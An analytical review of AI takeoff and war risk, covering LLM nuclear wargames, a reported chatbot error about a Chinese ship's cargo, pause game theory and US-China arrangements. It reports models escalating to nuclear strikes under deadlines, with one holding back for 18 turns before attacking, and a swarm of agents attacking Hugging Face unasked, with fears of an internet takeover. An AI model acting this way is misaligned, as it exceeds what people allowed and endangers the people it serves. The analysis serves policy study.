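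These two studies don't settle whether AI advice makes war more likely, which may depend on the model and the people it advises. An overcautious adviser could also be dangerous if a rival took the caution as permission to go further.

AI can also start a crisis without advising anyone. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* is a reporter's account of a game in Washington in which political staffers and China specialists dealt with a US-China crisis. In the game, an AI-enabled defensive system caused events to spin out of control. Such a game can help officials think through an event like this, but it is weak evidence of how often one would happen. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a wider set of fears, most of which are still predictions, including "flash wars" and planners who rely on fragile recommendations they can't inspect.

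### No government would let a model decide

An obvious objection to the nuclear simulations is that real governments don't plan to give language models control of nuclear weapons. Payne agrees that "no one proposes" it. Jensen and colleagues note that every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has promised, in some form, to leave the final say over nuclear use to people.

The objection is right about launch decisions, so Payne's 95% is not an estimate of the chance of nuclear war. But models can still influence a president's decision by helping staff prepare the options and helping analysts select the intelligence. Payne expects models to become more involved in choosing targets and assessing escalation. Chinese procurement requests show an interest in similar decision aids.

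Human control also works only if people check the AI's output. Wharton research reported by Defense One (2026) found that people who use language models spend less and less time examining the results, and rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots' flattering style gives users false confidence. Military analysts may be more careful because they have more training and more to lose than the typical user, but at least one seems to have trusted a chatbot too much.

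### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to examine the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified some of the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into an intelligence report, which circulated across the military.

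American forces were preparing to intercept the ship, with aircraft in the air and personnel getting ready to board, when a closer review found that the intelligence was wrong. CNN's sources called it "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

CNN first reported the incident on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). CNN's story relies on four anonymous sources, as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (Raw Story, 2026) places the analyst in Special Operations Command Pacific. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run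 newspaper Global Times, also includes many of the details about the aircraft and the chatbot.

The sources may have exaggerated how close the two countries came to war. In 1993, the United States wrongly accused the Chinese ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. The dispute remained diplomatic. A forced boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, because the crew might have resisted or a Chinese warship might have been nearby. But China would still have had strong reasons not to fight the United States over one cargo ship.

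A chatbot misidentified the cargo, but people share the blame, because an analyst passed on its answer and others acted on the report before anyone checked it properly. People have made similar mistakes without AI, but AI makes it easier for one person to turn a bad guess into a polished report, and it gives organisations more such reports to check.

This could become a larger problem, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose analysts write 100 alarming reports a year, 2% are entirely false, and reviewers catch 90% of the false ones. The military would then act on a false report about once every five years. If AI let the analysts write 500 reports a year with the same error rate, and the overloaded reviewers caught only 70% of the false ones, the military would act on three false reports a year. AI could help with the reviewing too, but a second model might well make the same mistake as the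 first.

Shen Yi of Fudan University told Global Times that AI's military advantages become risks when speed takes precedence over verification. That fits this incident, and the danger would be greater in a takeoff. The reviewers had time to correct the error because a ship moves slowly. If the report had been about a Chinese laboratory days from superintelligence, commanders would have felt much more pressure to act before checking it.

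If the boarding had succeeded, Chinese leaders might have found it hard to believe American officials who said that a chatbot had misread a manifest. Feng's article presents the episode as a reason for the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety. If the two countries warned each other in advance that such mistakes can happen, each might be more likely to believe the other's explanation after the next one.

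### Would a faster takeoff or more rivals change the results?

Hardly any of these studies vary the speed of change or the number of rivals. Payne's games come closest on speed, because 12 of the 21 had a deadline and the other nine were open-ended.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. On Payne's scale, 125 is nuclear signalling, 450 tactical nuclear use and 850 a threat of strategic attack. In open-ended games, the model's highest action was typically around 175, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, its typical highest action was 900, and it won six games out of eight. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the nineteenth, just as time ran out. Gemini, its opponent, had used the earlier restraint to predict its next move.

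A lagging state that expects its rival to become unbeatable by a certain date also faces a deadline and has the same reason to gamble at the last moment. The result somewhat supports the fear that a short takeoff would make a desperate attack more likely. It also suggests that a government's past caution may be a poor guide to how it will act under a deadline.

Deadlines may not fully explain the difference between the games with and without them. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins fell at random among its 12 games against other models, all six would fall in the eight deadline games about 3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the deadline games also used different scenarios. One involved the survival of a regime and another the fear of a first strike, both of which might encourage escalation even without a time limit. Payne acknowledges that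 the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Time pressure also didn't affect every model in the same way, since Claude typically peaked at about 850 with or without a deadline.

Payne's players also knew which turn would be the last. In a real takeoff, a government that was falling behind would have to guess when its last chance to strike would be. If it expected to lose that chance some time in the next two years, it might keep waiting for better information, or attack too early because it feared the moment had already arrived. A game could test this by hiding the deadline, or by letting spies give the players unreliable estimates of it.

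There is even less evidence on the number of rivals. Payne's games had two players, Intelligence Rising usually has four teams, and Rivera and colleagues used a group of nations. Comparing these studies reveals almost nothing about the effect of the number of rivals, because they also differ in their rules, their players and what counts as escalation. A useful experiment would be to run the same scenario with two, three and five rivals, changing nothing else.

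Such an experiment would have to be large. If war broke out in 20% of games with slow change and 40% of games with fast change, researchers would need about 80 games at each speed to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Testing every combination of three speeds and three numbers of rivals would take more than 700 games. RAND ran Two Moonshots only six times, and few senior officials can spare an afternoon for a game.

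Language models could play 700 games fairly cheaply, and Payne proposes using them to explore crises. But the results would be useful only if models responded to takeoff speed and extra rivals as people do, and the two Taiwan studies had conflicting results even on whether models or people are more aggressive. Researchers could use models to find the conditions that seem to matter most, then test only those on people. They could start small by running the Two Moonshots scenario with officials again, telling some groups that China promises AGI in two months and others that it promises AGI in five years.

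## What could lower the risk of war during a takeoff?

Governments could lower the risk of a preventive attack by protecting AI projects so that an attack would achieve little, giving the state that is behind some assurance about its future, or slowing the race. Better communication might also prevent a war caused by a mistake. Most of these measures take months or years to set up, so in a fast takeoff only those already in place would help.

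### Making an attack less useful

In his essay for RAND's collection on the AGI race, Karl Mueller describes three strategies for preventing attacks on AI projects. He calls them "protect and preempt," "threaten and respond," and "reassure and reward."

A state can make an attack unlikely to succeed by intercepting missiles, concealing or hardening its facilities, or spreading the work over many sites, including some in allied countries. Missiles, hacking and the bribery of researchers each require different defences, so a government has to prepare for all of them. It has to do so in advance, which costs money and slows AI progress, and a government that badly wants to be first will resent the delay. An attacker can still target any weak point that remains. Mueller notes that a state could also protect itself by destroying its rival's means of attack first, but this could start the war it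 was supposed to prevent.

Countries can deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. American and Chinese nuclear weapons already discourage large attacks, and crippling the American AI industry by force would require a large attack, not just a few strikes with low casualties. Nuclear weapons do much less to discourage small or deniable attacks. A leader can make a threat more believable by drawing a red line, though the rival may then feel safe going right up to it. Placing data centres near cities also makes a threat more believable, because a strike would kill many people and escalation would look more likely. MAIM's supporters instead recommend placing data centres away from cities.

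Reassurance makes peace look better to the rival than attacking. Mueller's examples include joint development by American and Chinese companies, openness about AI programmes, and deliberately leaving one's own AI infrastructure exposed.

These strategies can conflict. A well-protected data centre can't also reassure rivals by being exposed, and technology that a state shares to calm a rival may help the rival attack. Mueller therefore favours steps that interfere little with the other strategies, such as building spare capacity and getting better at tracing attacks. Spare capacity would also help against any number of rivals, whereas threats deter less when a victim has several suspects.

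#### When protection looks like preparation

A rival may think it will soon be unable to stop a well-protected project. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that an American project is a bid for dominance, in which case the rival would lose 100. An attack has a 60% chance of stopping the project but brings a loss of 25. Compared with never attacking, an immediate attack is worth 5 (half of 60, minus 25). If the rival will learn the truth within a year, it waits, because it can then attack only if the threat is real, which makes waiting worth 17.5.

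Now suppose the United States starts hardening its data centres, so that by the end of the year an attack will have only a 20% chance of success. Attacking then would do the rival more harm than good, even if the threat is real. Waiting is now worth nothing, so the rival attacks at once. If the United States had finished the work before the rival became suspicious, an immediate attack would have been worth −15, and the rival would have had no reason to launch it.

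These numbers are invented, but they suggest that protection is safest when a state builds it early. A takeoff lasting a year or two may be the worst time to start, because the rival can see the work and has time to act before it is finished.

### Making it safer to wait

A rising state could also promise to share what it gains. In the earlier example of a sudden jump in power, war was worth 4 to the declining state and waiting was worth 1. If the rising state could make a binding promise to hand over a third of the good in every later round, waiting would also be worth 4. The rising state would keep the other two thirds, much more than it could expect from a war.

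The rising state has a commitment problem, because once it is strong enough, it no longer has to keep its promise. If it promised the declining state half instead of a third, the declining state would still need to be about 67% sure that the rising state would keep its word. More rivals would make a deal harder to reach. If three rivals each had the same odds in a war and each required a third, the rising state would have nothing left.

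Mueller thinks rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour, so that both sides lose something if the arrangement ends. A state can also reassure a rival by remaining vulnerable to punishment, but only if the rival believes its punishment could do enough damage. The American AI industry would be hard to keep vulnerable in this way because it is large, mostly private and full of duplicate facilities. Even a multinational project that excluded China might reassure Beijing somewhat, if America's partners seemed likely to restrain the United States.

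He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military value of AGI. The American government would give up little by following this advice, but it can't easily do so, because companies looking for investors have an incentive to exaggerate and get more attention than the government does.

#### Restraint and resilience

Michael Mazarr proposes "Resilient Equilibrium" as an alternative to deterrence by sabotage. He wants the United States and China to commit formally not to attack each other's AI progress, and to work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He also calls for better intelligence on rival programmes, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience, including dispersed data centres and infrastructure that keeps working during a cyberattack.

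Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. In his view, peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike.

His plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. In that case, no country would gain mastery over the rest in a single month. The main danger would be a series of separate emergencies, such as an engineered disease or an AI system out of control, and bombing the other country's data centres would not solve any of them.

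Mazarr accepts that one dramatic threshold could change this. A promise not to attack would be hardest to keep in a fast takeoff, because the lagging state might have only days in which attacking could still help it. Resilience would still be useful if it were already in place, and it would also help against third countries that had made no promise.

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy has much in common with Mazarr's but is meant to depend less on how AI develops. The name refers to riding out an attack, as second-strike nuclear forces are meant to do. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to the whole transition to AGI. They want the United States to have a sturdier AI industry and to develop ways to counter the military capabilities that a rival's AI might produce. Their aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the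 race or slow it down.

If this worked, a country could fall some months behind without being at its rival's mercy, which would remove much of the case for preventive war. But countermeasures also take time to build, and none would work against a decisive strategic advantage. The strategy is therefore promising if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, but much less so if he is wrong.

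### Would a state pause out of self-interest?

Slowing or stopping AI development would reduce the shift in power itself. The usual objection is that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, so each state would cheat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that this isn't always true.

In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The payoffs are:

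- 1 for winning safely
- 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the winner's advantage
- −C for both states if there is a disaster

The chance of disaster is 15% if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. But racing improves a state's chance of winning. At the lowest level of uncertainty the paper illustrates, racing against an equal rival that pauses raises that chance from 50% to 82%.

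Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1). If both states pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that breaks the pause can expect

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

which is less than 0.5 once C is above about 1.6. Neither state then gains by cheating. But if the rival is already racing, a state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning, and pausing is the better choice only if C is above about 8.9. Between these two values, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do the same.

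The table applies the paper's formulas to less evenly matched states and shows what happens as C, the cost of a disaster, increases.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Depends on trust | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 75% | Below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | Never | Above 3.9 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

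In the last row, the leader will probably win anyway, so it can be careful. The laggard's best chance of winning is to skimp on safety, and it races unless it is very afraid of a disaster. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". It means a large American lead might not make a pause easy, since the United States might stop and China might not.

Sharing the benefits would help. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for two equal states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about the technology also helps, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

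In the model, though, a state that "pauses" can still be the first to build superintelligence, and it does so with no risk. This is closer to careful development than to a moratorium, which would postpone the benefits for everyone. The result also depends on the 15% risk from racing, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk were 5%, equal states would keep to a pause only if C were above 2.9.

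The model has only two players and doesn't include war. Roussel and colleagues expect a stable pause to be less likely with more states. They also treat the contest as a single choice, so their result can't show how states would behave in the last weeks of a takeoff. At that point, a government that is sure its rival is about to deploy may rush no matter how bad a disaster would be, as in Tan's suicide region.

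They argue that governments are coming to see a loss of control over AI as more damaging. In one poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. But most of this evidence comes from Western countries in 2023 and 2024, while the model depends on how leaders in Washington and Beijing see the danger. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

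### Pacing the frontier

The best-known proposal to slow down comes from the head of a company in the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their faults. He changed his mind because AI progress accelerated, which he dates to about the summer of 2026, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

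He doesn't want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each one safe, and proposes three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the problem of checking compliance seriously.

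Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. But as *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out, his essay says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Suppose American companies are 12 months from some dangerous capability and Chinese companies are 18 months from it. The Americans could work at two thirds of full speed and arrive at the same time as the Chinese. That would gain only six months and leave two equal rivals, each strongly tempted to cut corners. The rest of the time Amodei wants would have to come from an agreement with China.

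Critics disagree about whether the United States can safely slow down even this much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks it can't. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks it can, because America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, not a research lead of a few months. As AI takes over more research, those chips will run more AI researchers and experiments, so the United States could slow down and speed up again later. Parrack considers several ways this might fail. China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, export controls might stop working, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

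Bauschard worries, however, that a huge American advantage could make China think its chance to act is running out, which might lead it to move against Taiwan or American AI companies. At Parrack's nine-to-one ratio, Washington may conclude that it can safely slow down, but Beijing would still have reason to fear what Washington could do when it speeds up again.

Bauschard also asks what it means to lead in AI, since one country could have the best models while the other has more drones and factories. This is a useful correction to the idea of a single race, but it is less convincing if takeoff is so fast that software matters before anyone can build more factories.

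In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

So far, AI companies mostly police themselves. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the voluntary accord Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

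In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. He wants to work with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips, but China may not find that combination very reassuring.

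A speed limit would help most if it took effect before a fast takeoff, because it could stretch weeks of progress over months. But American law would bind only companies in the United States. As foreign companies moved closer to the frontier, the Americans would also feel less able to slow down.

### Checking a pause, and ending one

A pause could make war more likely if it ended suddenly. Suppose both countries stop training larger models for two years but keep making chips, and each country's stock of chips triples every year. The first to leave the agreement could start a training run with nine times as much computing power as before the pause. It might then make two years of progress in a few months. In the bargaining model, this would turn a gradual shift in power into a jump.

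A pause would make sense only until a little more safety work was worth less than getting ahead of the rival. Roussel and colleagues expect that states would see that moment coming. If both governments could predict roughly when it would come, each might try to leave the pause slightly earlier than the other.

An agreement could reduce this danger by limiting chips as well as training, and by lifting the limits in stages. It would also need inspectors who could detect cheating quickly. In an earlier example, a government needed about 14 weeks to respond to a takeoff. If an agreement left a cheater 10 weeks from superintelligence, that government would have too little time to respond, and it might prefer to attack as soon as it suspected cheating.

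Amodei's embedded evaluators would make cheating at known companies harder, though China would have to admit them too. They would not find a secret laboratory, so inspectors would also have to track chips. While the two leading powers paused, other countries could catch up, and there might be four leading powers by the end of the agreement.

### Why ordinary arms control fits AI badly

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in RAND's collection, think most attempts to limit AI by treaty will fail. They base this on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces.

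AI is hard to control by treaty because its military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and it is used throughout the economy. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control. The same model might plan deliveries or air strikes, and inspectors who saw enough to check a treaty would also see military and commercial secrets. Ships and aircraft are also widespread, but a warship looks different from a ferry. A civilian nuclear programme can hide a military one, but the nuclear industry is small and separate, so inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about the country's army.

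AI may push other weapons into the dead zone too. A warship without a crew doesn't need cabins or life support, so it could look just like an automated cargo ship.

Governments may be able to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they were putting missiles in remote underground silos to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. This let outsiders tell the two apart, although that wasn't the purpose. Governments could deliberately create a similar difference by running military AI on separate networks and different hardware, or by adding technical markers that inspectors could check.

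Vaynman and Volpe want a cartel of the leading states and companies to set these standards. AI is too widespread for any single country to impose them, and they think even the United States and China together could not. Members would follow one set of rules and impose stricter ones on everyone else. Companies might join to win government contracts, keep access to large markets, and get help with the cost of complying.

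But in 2026 the Pentagon quickly adopted commercial models, even on its classified networks, which makes it harder to distinguish civilian from military AI.

The cartel also wouldn't slow a takeoff. It would make AI weapons easier to identify, but a laboratory could build superintelligence without building a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at about the same time and that outsiders will hear about breakthroughs. Both assumptions might be false in a fast takeoff. Still, their plan suits a world with several leading powers better than most other plans do, if the cartel has few enough members for each to watch the rest.

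Their argument is strongest against inspecting models. An agreement to count chips would reveal less, though they doubt that export controls can do much to hold China back, and point to DeepSeek's success despite the controls. Parrack thinks the shortage of chips is what keeps China behind. If Parrack is right, chips are also the best thing for a treaty to limit.

### What the United States and China have agreed

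US and Chinese economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Their talks preceded Trump and Xi Jinping's second meeting of 2026, held in Washington during Xi's state visit from 23 to 25 September.

The governments then announced that they had set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official statements. The American statement calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while China's calls it the AI Dialogue. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*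 (2026) adds that the two countries would speed up work on military crisis communications.

The announced terms could prevent a war triggered by a mistake, even though they don't limit AI development or provide for inspections. If an AI system built in one country attacked the other's power grid, or a chatbot misread a ship's cargo, officials could explain within minutes, but the other side would need some reason to believe them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before such a crisis comes.

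An incident channel is one of the few measures that could help in a two-week takeoff, if it already works and leaders trust it. Leaders can use it to correct a false belief about an attack, but it can't make promises about future power more credible. A channel between two countries also leaves out other rivals, so five powers would need ten such channels or one that they all shared.

Cooperation looked less certain by 2 October, a week after the summit, when The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down appeals to work more closely with Beijing. The incident channel doesn't require much trust, so it could survive that refusal, but a shared speed limit or a pause would need much more trust. Trump and Xi had planned two more meetings before the end of the year, at international summits in China and the United States.
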